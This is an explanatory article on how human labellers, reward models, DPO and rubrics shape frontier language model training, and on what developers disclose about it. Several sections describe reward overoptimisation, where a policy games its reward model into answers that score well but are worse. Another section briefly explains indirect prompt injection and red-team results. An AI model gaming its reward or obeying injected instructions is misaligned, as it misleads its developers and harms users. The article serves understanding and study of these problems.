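# Why human feedback remains in frontier model training, and how labellers help establish ground truth

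## What is human feedback, and where does it enter training?

Human feedback is any judgement by a person that a developer uses to train or test an AI model. The person may pick the better of two answers, rate a single answer, write an example answer, correct a faulty one, or write the criteria for a good one. The people who do this are called labellers. They include crowdworkers, specialists on contract (doctors, lawyers, programmers) and the developer's own employees. A label is a recorded judgement on a single item, such as "answer A is better than answer B".

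Large language models are the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and frontier models are the most capable of them at any given time. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and it writes by producing one token after another. Developers build these models in stages, and at every stage the material can come from both people and machines.

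| Stage | What people may supply | What machines may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Books, web pages and code, written for other reasons | Synthetic text, filtering |
| Imitation of demonstrations | Prompts and example answers | Example answers from another model |
| Training on comparisons | Choices between two answers | Choices by an AI model, pairs built from automatic checks |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards or rubrics | Problems, reference answers, tests, grading criteria | Further problems, the checking itself, grading against the criteria |
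| Evaluation | Test questions, expert grades, attempts to break the model | Automated tests, grading by an AI model |

To follow the process through one example, suppose a user types, "My ferritin came back at 9 and the lab flagged it as low. What does that mean?" Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and in an adult, a reading of 9 nanograms per millilitre means the body's iron reserves have run down. A good answer has to explain this correctly, admit that the number doesn't show why it happened, and use words a worried person can follow.

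### Pretraining

In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the model to better predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Nathan Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026) puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and says labs gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much data as they train on. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, from sources including crawled web pages, licensed datasets, printed works and the output of other AI models.

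People wrote most of this material, including textbook chapters on anaemia, nurses' replies to strangers on forums, and a good deal of nonsense. Although it is full of human judgement, very little of it is human feedback, because the writers were not judging or teaching a model.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. In an example from Lambert's slides, the base version of Llama 3.1 was given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush and then carried on listing other politicians and their offices. Tülu 3, an assistant built by further training of the same base model, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped. A base model might follow the ferritin question with a second question, or with another patient's blood results, since that is what often comes next on a web page. The model probably contains the facts about iron,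 but it doesn't reliably respond to a question with an answer.

### Demonstrations

Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it usually begins with training the model to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. Someone writes a good reply to the ferritin question, and training raises the probability of each token in that reply, given the question and the tokens before it. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that it scores only the tokens in the answer. From this point on, researchers often call the model the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions. Here, the action is an answer.

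Models have taken over a large share of the work of writing demonstrations. By Lambert's rough count, InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, used about 10,000 examples at this step, while Tülu 3 used about a million two years later. Few developers would pay people to write a million careful answers. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on the subject, Lambert says that early post-training relied heavily on human-written answers. Apart from comparisons, he says, developers now mainly want people to write prompts and to set tasks at the limit of what models can do. The choice of prompts matters because it determines which topics post-training covers. If no prompt mentions a lab result, for example, the model has to generalise from the closest topics that are covered.

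Researchers disagree about how much this training can add to a model. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper that Lambert quotes, argued that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly selects the format in which to use it. Lambert similarly thinks that post-training draws out ability the base model already has, but that early recipes drew out far less than they could have. He leaves open whether the heavy reinforcement learning of the last two years also teaches new abilities.

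### Comparisons and the reward model

A demonstration requires somebody to write a good answer. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, and it is easier than writing a formula for "clear, accurate and not alarming", which nobody knows how to do. Developers therefore collect comparisons. A comparison (also called a preference) is a label that records which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

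Suppose the model produces two replies about a ferritin result. One explains that iron stores are low and blames heavy periods, without having asked about the user. The other explains the same result, lists the common causes and suggests asking a doctor which of them applies. The labeller picks the second. The interface often offers a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early work used eight points, because an even number prevents ties. Lambert notes that developers then reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training on them.

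The preferred answer may still be wrong, as Lambert also points out, because a comparison only ranks the replies. Both replies might misstate what ferritin is, and the label would still accurately record that one was less bad.

During training the policy generates far more answers than people could read. So the developer first trains a second model, the reward model, on the comparisons, until it tends to give the winners higher scores than the losers. The reward model can then score any answer, including ones that no person has seen. Reinforcement learning does the rest:

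1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores them.
3. An algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

The penalty is there because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a policy under enough pressure will find answers that score well and are not good. (Some developers use a method called direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves.)

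Even if people supply every label, the reward model does nearly all the scoring at this stage, extrapolating from a comparatively small set of human judgements. Lambert reports that comparisons work best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write differently and make different mistakes. Older labels, such as those collected two years ago, are therefore less useful than their number suggests.

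Developers can also automate the choice between answers. Labels that an AI model produces in place of a person are called AI feedback, and a language model that scores or compares answers is called an AI judge. The judge may follow a constitution, a set of written principles that an AI model applies when it criticises, compares or revises answers. Some pairs need neither a human nor an AI judge. For a maths problem, a program can pair an answer that reaches the known result with one that doesn't.

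Lambert says that much of the feedback in this step now comes from AI, and that outsiders do not know the exact balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models. People still provide some of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report released with the model, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers it engages through data platforms. The company's training summary for the same model adds a less formal source, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. The summary does not give the number of preferences that came from people.

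### Verifiable rewards and rubrics

For some tasks, a developer can replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which is a training score computed by an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or a final number matches the known answer. The policy tries a problem many times, the check marks each attempt, and training favours whatever led to a pass. No labeller reads the attempts, but the problem and its correct answer or tests still have to come from a source such as a person, an existing exam or another model.

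The ferritin question is hard to grade this way. A program could check that the reply contains the words "low iron", but a careless or frightening reply would pass as easily as a good one. For such tasks developers use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading an answer, usually written for one task. A physician's rubric here might give points for saying that iron stores are depleted and for explaining that the cause needs investigation, and take points away for telling the user to start high-dose iron without seeing anyone. The physician writes the rubric once, and a judge, usually an AI, can then use it to grade thousands of attempts.

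Writing these lists has become a job. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), describes a project with several hundred workers at Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. The workers invented questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed in detail what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. According to the article, AI companies pay professionals to create tests for work such as financial analysis and advertising copy because, unlike code, it can't be run to see whether it works.

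The tasks are also getting larger. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Mercor has bought a maker of simulated office software. AI agents can practise whole jobs inside the software, on tasks and rubrics that Mercor's experts write.

### Evaluation

The developer tests the model at intervals during training and before release. Much of this testing is automatic, but people take part where the question is hard to score or the stakes are high. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again mentions paid workers, who do safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) as well as preference selection. It also describes an exercise in which five PhD-level biologists, working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to devise ways of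 developing resistance to engineered pathogens. Independent experts graded their work. For the ferritin prompt, a physician might read a sample of the model's replies, or an AI judge might grade all of them against a rubric that physicians wrote.

With that second option, someone has to check the judge. Developers usually have people label a sample of the same answers, then compute the agreement rate, which is the share of items on which the judge and a labeller give the same label. Two labellers can be compared in the same way. In this test the human labels serve as the ground truth, meaning the developer treats them as correct, though they may not be. Physicians can be wrong about ferritin, and they can disagree about how much reassurance a stranger needs.

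### How the recipe came about

Researchers were training agents on human scores by 2008, but the current line of work began in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between short clips of play. Others applied the method to language models in 2019, and in 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train models to summarise text. In 2022 InstructGPT established the standard sequence of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning, and ChatGPT brought it to the public the same year. At the end of that year, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced some of the human comparisons with AI ones. The Tülu 3 project named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made it popular in early 2025. During 2025 researchers used rubrics to extend the idea to tasks without a checkable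 answer. In March 2026 Lambert said that human preferences had not gone away, though the industry's attention had moved elsewhere.

### The puzzle

AI judges label data for a small fraction of what people charge. Frontier models now do better than most labellers on many of the tasks that labellers judge. One would therefore expect the market for human judgement to be shrinking.

Spending on human feedback is growing, and specialists can command high rates. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, gives advertised rates of up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for an expert in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70%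 on a year earlier. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models discussed here. These companies are the best placed to automate the work, and they include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, which comes to some $400 million in six months through a single supplier.

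## How does labelling differ from training?

Labelling produces the data that training later uses to change a model. When a labeller picks the better of two replies about ferritin, the choice adds a row to a dataset, containing the prompt, both replies, which one won, and perhaps a note on how strongly the labeller preferred it. The row doesn't affect any model's behaviour until someone runs a training job on it.

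Training is a computation that the developer runs later. The training program calculates a loss, a number that is higher the worse the model's output fits the data. It then works out how each of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) affects the loss, adjusts them all slightly to lower it, and repeats this many times.

Because labelling and training are separate steps, the developer can decide how to use a label after the labeller has finished. It can train a reward model on the label, or train the policy directly on the labelled pair. It can also use the label to filter training data, as in rejection sampling, where the model writes several replies to a prompt, someone ranks them, and the developer trains on the top-ranked reply as if it were a demonstration. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel,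 2025) explains this method step by step. The developer can also use the label only as a test. Some chat apps show users two replies and ask which is better, and Lambert notes that companies may train on these choices or only use them to compare models. Choices used only for comparison don't change any weights, though they may well determine which model gets released.

### From a comparison to a score

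To train a reward model, the developer needs a formula that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r, and sets the probability that a labeller prefers A to B at

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 50%, and it rises towards 100% as A's score increases relative to B's. The formula therefore allows for disagreement. A prediction of 75% means that about one label in four should go to B.

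Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can determine only the gap between scores. Adding 10 to every score, or even a different amount for each prompt, leaves all the predictions the same, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself.

A label also leaves out the reason for the choice. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply, perhaps for the name or perhaps for the caveat, and a reward model trained on this comparison could learn to give higher scores for either.

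The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. Training lowers the average of this loss over all the comparisons:

loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

Suppose the reward model scores reply A 1.1 points above reply B. It then predicts that the labeller will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)), or 75%. If the labeller chose A, the loss is −ln 0.75, about 0.29. If the labeller chose B, even by mistake, the loss is −ln 0.25, about 1.39.

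| Lead of A over B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Training widens the gap if A is labelled the winner and narrows it if B is. The size of the update equals the probability the model had given to the other outcome, so here the unexpected label produces an update three times as large (0.75 against 0.25). If three in four labellers prefer A, the gap settles at about 1.1, where three small updates in one direction cancel one large update in the other. This is how yes-or-no choices produce a graded score. When each pair has only one label, the updates have to balance across similar pairs, so a mistaken label on an unusual prompt may have nothing to offset it.

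The formula ignores how strongly the labeller preferred one response, but a developer can include that information. According to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course, Meta did so for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin based on the labellers' ratings from the gap between the two scores. With a margin of 1, the 1.1-point lead above would give a loss of 0.64 instead of 0.29, and training would keep pushing the two scores apart.

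### From a score to a behaviour

With the reward model supplying the scores, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the average value of

r(y) − β × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here y is an answer from the policy, π(y) is the probability the policy gives it, and π₀(y) is the probability the starting model gave it. The second term is the drift penalty. If training has tripled the probability of an answer, the penalty for that answer is about 1.1β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The labels do not appear in this objective, so labellers influence this stage only through r.

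The objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If the starting model was equally likely to give two ferritin replies whose rewards differ by 1.1, the trained policy at β = 1 gives the higher-reward one three times as often, which reproduces the labellers' 75–25 split. With the same labels, the ratio is nine to one at β = 0.5 and about 60,000 to one at β = 0.1, where the reply that a quarter of the labellers preferred has practically vanished.

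The penalty is becoming less common in newer training. Lambert reports that the recipes for two recent Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it. He attributes this partly to verifiable rewards, which are much less prone to the failure the penalty guards against, and partly to agents that use tools over many steps, where other instabilities are more pressing.

### Direct preference optimisation

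Direct preference optimisation does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the best solution just described and turned it around. If a reward function determines the best policy, then a policy also implies a reward function for which it would be the best:

r(y) = β × log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

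Nobody can easily compute the constant, because it involves a sum over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. Writing W for the winner and L for the loser, the implied reward gap is

gap = β × log(π(W) / π₀(W)) − β × log(π(L) / π₀(L))

and the loss is once again −log(1 / (1 + exp(−gap))). The developer can minimise it with ordinary training on a fixed dataset, without having the policy write anything new.

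Each update raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and the push is stronger when the policy's implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. If the labeller flips the label, the policy learns to favour the other reply. The change to each token is small. At β = 0.1, a score gap of 1.1 requires the log-probabilities to shift by 11 in total, but spread over two 100-token replies, that is a change of 5 or 6% per token.

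Rafailov and colleagues' method matched or beat the reinforcement learning they compared it against on summaries and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. It is simpler and needs less compute, but the policy gets feedback only on the pairs in the dataset, whereas a reward model can score new answers the policy generates.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT is old now, but its developers described their labelling in unusual detail. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, choosing people who did well on a screening test about sensitive content. The training then went through the three stages:

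1. The contractors wrote demonstrations, which gave a training set of about 13,000 prompts with answers.
2. They ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. These rankings trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters.
3. The policy practised on about 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers. This stage used no new human labels.

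A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the second stage yielded well over a hundred thousand pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, however, so the dataset contained closer to 33,000 independent human judgements. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate observation, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. They got better results by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

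That was enough to change the model's behaviour a great deal. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

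The test prompts came from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training, so InstructGPT was answering prompts that no labeller had seen. Contractors who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Separately, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. The labellers themselves agreed on about 73% of comparisons. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet the model would write a short story in French on request.

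InstructGPT's training also left it with some unwanted behaviour. Labellers had instructions to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model generalised too broadly from the labels and favoured hedging. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. They guess that the training set contained too few questions with a false premise for the model to learn to challenge one.

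### What happens where labels are thin

A reward model that ranks most pairs of answers correctly can still be a bad training target, because optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores, and those include any that the reward model badly overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. Two are common (49% each), with true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third is rare (2%) and has a true quality of 0.4, but the reward model gives it the highest score because it has a feature that the model wrongly rewards. Someone checking typical output would not notice the error, because the reward model ranks the two common answers correctly. If the rare answer outscores the best one by 0.1, it stays at around 2% of the output with β = 1, but becomes about six times as likely as the best answer with β = 0.02.

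Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at scale in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Consulting people at every step would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the smaller models, and checked the results with the gold model. They tried both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

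In both cases the small model's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a reflects the initial gain, and b reflects how fast it erodes. The first curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance, the policy is no better than when it started. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

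Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the policy producing answers unlike those the labels cover. For example, longer answers might always be better within the training data. The reward model then learns that length is good, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers even after this stops helping. More labels delay the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same labels four times gave no improvement, while four times as many labels helped substantially. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the quality reached at a given amount of drift, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

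This failure, which researchers call over-optimisation, differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of the same course that an over-optimised policy gets more reward even on new prompts, but the reward no longer matches what users want. Measuring reward on held-out prompts therefore won't expose the problem. Someone has to check the policy against a judgement it wasn't trained to satisfy. In one example Lambert describes, Anthropic split its comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one model and scored it with both.

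Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in direct preference optimisation and two related methods. When the policy could drift freely, it was often at its best after a quarter of the data and got worse from there. The paper's explanation is that the loss constrains only the relation between the winning and losing answers, so both can become less likely during training while probability shifts to answers that no one has compared. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, was less affected than the smallest.

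*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how the peak depends on the number of labels. Its theory and experiments both suggest that the best achievable gain grows with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. The experiments used from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model instead of people. This 500-fold increase raises √log M by 40%. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. The theory also gives a rule for setting the drift penalty. The distance a policy can safely move grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so a developer with few labels should stop early.

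Aouad and colleagues also made the labels noisy, so that about a third differed from the gold model's preference. The pattern held, though the fit was slightly looser. Random errors therefore seem tolerable, at least when there are many labels. But human mistakes are often not random, and the experiments that used a gold model share a limit here, because they all treated its preferences as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a second gap, between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

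### Why labels go stale

The same mechanism explains why buying one large dataset isn't enough. Suppose an early version of the policy often blames a low ferritin result on heavy periods without asking whether the user has them, and labellers mark those replies down. After training, the policy rarely makes that mistake, so the old comparisons cover a contrast that hardly ever comes up. The new replies differ in ways the reward model hasn't been trained to score.

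Developers therefore repeat the cycle. They collect comparisons on the current policy's answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds divide up the same total distance d, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. This assumes the constants a and b stay the same across rounds.

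Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the cycle four times, with small models and a gold model as the labeller. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains tailed off after the third round. Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked best, so old labels were still worth keeping, though insufficient by themselves. Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was the safe choice, because policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

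In commercial practice, the rounds follow a delivery schedule. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract of around $500,000, with the supplier delivering a batch every week for six weeks. The developer throws out much of the early material while the two sides sort out the instructions, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Llama 2 went through 14 such stages. If the developer's training pipeline isn't ready when the batches arrive, the labels go out of date and most of the money is wasted.

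### What the labeller does not decide

The labeller chooses between two answers. Other people make most of the decisions that determine what the choice will do, and InstructGPT again offers a well-documented case:

- Customers supplied most of the prompts, by trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website. For much of the project they came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees. The labellers usually could not see what a customer wanted an answer for.
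- Researchers wrote the guidelines and settled unclear cases in a shared chat room. For the training data they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first, and for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person could properly give the same pair opposite labels.
- To save money, the researchers had one person label most comparisons. Where labellers would have disagreed, the reward model learned something like an average. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that this may be wrong for text about a minority group, whose members' labels might deserve more weight.
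- The developer sets the weight of the labels against everything else in training. OpenAI mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, because without it the model got worse at several standard language tasks.
- The developer also picks the optimiser, the strength of the drift penalty and the moment to stop.

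## What do frontier developers still use people for?

OpenAI published how many contractors it hired for InstructGPT, how many prompts they ranked and how often they agreed. Developers of today's frontier models describe the kinds of work they pay people for but give almost none of these figures. Most of what they disclose is in the system card or model card released with a model, and in the summary of training content that the European Union's AI Act requires from companies offering general-purpose models there.

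The EU form has headings for public datasets, private datasets, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and everything else. It has no heading specifically for paid human judgement, so each company has reported it in a different place.

### What the developers disclose

Anthropic is the most explicit about comparisons. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a short section on "crowd workers", the people who do preference selection and safety testing. Anthropic says it uses only platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow safe workplace practices, but gives no headcount, pay rate or number of labels. According to its privacy notice on model training, which covers all its models, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Anthropic also mentions carefully prepared examples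 and Constitutional AI in the notice.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an index that grades developers on openness, quotes the company naming data-labelling services and paid contractors among its sources. Anthropic's training summary for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for both images and text, and says the company may use data from its employees' work with unreleased models. So people do compare answers for Anthropic, which also uses AI feedback, but only the company knows the proportions.

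Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews these cards, found no meaningful difference between the training section of its card and the earlier ones (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Paid workers therefore probably still choose between answers to train the newest Claude. But the repeated text is poor evidence of how many comparisons they make, because Anthropic could have cut the number by nine-tenths or doubled it and kept the same wording.

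OpenAI discloses a different kind of work in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Under "other sources", the company says that it and its vendors create data to improve its models on a wide variety of tasks. The only example is data that experienced professionals made to represent real knowledge work. The summary does not mention comparisons, ratings or AI feedback. It gives more space to synthetic data, naming GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources and saying that more specialised models may generate examples for instruction following, reasoning, coding, safety and evaluation.

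The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains reinforcement learning in general terms and does not mention labellers. Later, OpenAI describes teaching the model its Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, using a large and varied set of examples in which the rules apply to real situations. OpenAI does not say in that passage whether people or another model wrote the examples and decided which responses to them were good.

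OpenAI may still be collecting comparisons. It says it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, if their privacy settings allow it. Those interactions could include choices between two replies, but OpenAI doesn't break them down by type.

Google mentions comparisons only in the phrase "human-preference data". Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists this as part of the post-training data, along with instruction tuning data and reinforcement learning data. The summary covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, which begins in November 2025 and ends with Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it excludes Gemini 4. Google also reports using datasets that come "directly from its workforce", but doesn't explain what the workforce did.

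The same three items appear in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* and in Google's training summary for Gemma 4, a model whose weights anyone can download. Google therefore lists human preferences in the training of both a closed model and an open-weight one. But because the wording is repeated, it is a weak guide to how any particular model was trained. It also leaves open whether Google paid for the preferences, took them from users' clicks or found them in a public dataset. Stanford's graders had a similar complaint in December 2025, when they gave Google zero for its answer on how it acquires data. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* quotes that answer, in which Google said it uses most of the usual industry methods and then listed what the datasets contain.

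| Developer and models | Human comparisons | AI comparisons | Data from specialists | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1) | Yes, by paid workers | Names Constitutional AI, but not how much of the preference data it supplies | Not described in the training summary | The number of labels, and the split between people and AI |
| OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Not mentioned in the training summary | Not mentioned in the training summary | Yes, for knowledge work | Whether anyone compares answers, and how much the professionals produced |
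| Google (Gemini 3 Pro family) | Yes, "human-preference data" | Not mentioned in the training summary | Not described in the training summary | Who expressed the preferences, how many there were, and how Google got them |

All three companies also train on text that their own models generated. The disclosures therefore show only that human judgement was still going into frontier models in 2026, not how much. A company that had bought 500 comparisons could fill in the EU form the same way as one that had bought five million.

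Occasionally more detail gets out by accident. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet, reportedly made by the labelling company Surge AI, that told gig workers which websites to use and which to avoid when improving Claude's responses. It was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed it out. A supplier that tells its workers which sources are reliable helps decide what counts as a good answer, and the labellers and the model's users probably don't know it has this role.

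### People as testers

Developers also use human judgement to evaluate finished models, and they describe this work more openly than training. To measure factual errors in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took old ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing a mistake. It then checked whether the new model made any error in the same situation, and whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. These users acted as unpaid labellers, supplying difficult cases that would have been hard to find by reading ordinary conversations, most of which contain nothing of interest. OpenAI doesn't say whether a person or a model judged Astra's answers.

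Adversarial testing is increasingly automated. OpenAI uses a family of attacker models called GPT-Red to both train and test its models. In one kind of attack, indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or file for an AI agent to read and obey. On OpenAI's internal test, the share of these attacks that its model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. The company still draws some of its test requests from human adversarial testers, but people who wrote hostile prompts for a living in 2022 now compete with a program that can generate them continuously.

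An outside test produced a worse result than the almost perfect internal figure. Gray Swan, a security company, supplied 1,810 attacks of its own. OpenAI reports that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would have succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous model. This result isn't directly comparable with the internal figure, which is an average over single queries. Gray Swan also builds automated attackers, so the test doesn't cleanly compare people with machines. It does suggest that a developer's own attackers miss weaknesses that an independent party can find.

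Developers still go to experts when nobody can write down the right answer in advance. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had specialists work with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

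That last score is hard to get any other way. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated how novel a small variation on existing work was, and cited papers only loosely related to the problem. A model with those faults would probably be an unreliable grader of reports it had helped write. But the participants' statements about what they could have done unaided are also guesses, and people who have just used a helpful tool may well overrate it.

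### From crowdworkers to specialists

OpenAI did not require the InstructGPT labellers to have a profession. By 2026 it was specifically mentioning experienced professionals in its legal disclosures, and the Mercor workers in ifeng's report were spending hours on a single task. The buyer's and the workers' accounts seem to describe the same change.

The ferritin question shows why it happened. In 2022 a careful layperson could see that one reply had blamed heavy periods without asking and the other had not. Frontier models now seldom make such a basic mistake. Two replies might differ only in whether they suggest taking iron tablets every day or every other day, and in whether that schedule suits this patient. A layperson can still say which reply reads better, but the label would record taste on a question that has a medical answer, and a reward model trained on many such labels would learn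 that taste.

Specialists are also doing different work, writing tasks with grading criteria, which is better value for developers than comparisons. Comparing two answers takes a few minutes, but the result applies only to that pair and becomes less useful as the model changes during training. A task with written criteria takes hours, but the developer can reuse it on later models. It stops being useful for training once the model succeeds every time, because no attempt is better than the others. This probably explains why Lambert finds developers asking for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

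xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the clearest case of a developer switching from general labellers to specialists. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 people, around a third of the team that labelled data for its Grok models. The company was scaling back general roles, and it announced at the same time that it would expand its specialist team tenfold. The work of the people it laid off had become replaceable, but xAI still planned to pay for human feedback from specialists.

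Anthropic still uses the term "crowd workers" and lists preference selection first among their tasks, so saying that experts have replaced the crowd oversimplifies. But the term describes how a company finds its workers, and it includes a cardiologist who signs up through a data platform. Readers therefore can't tell from the heading in a system card how much expertise went into the labels.

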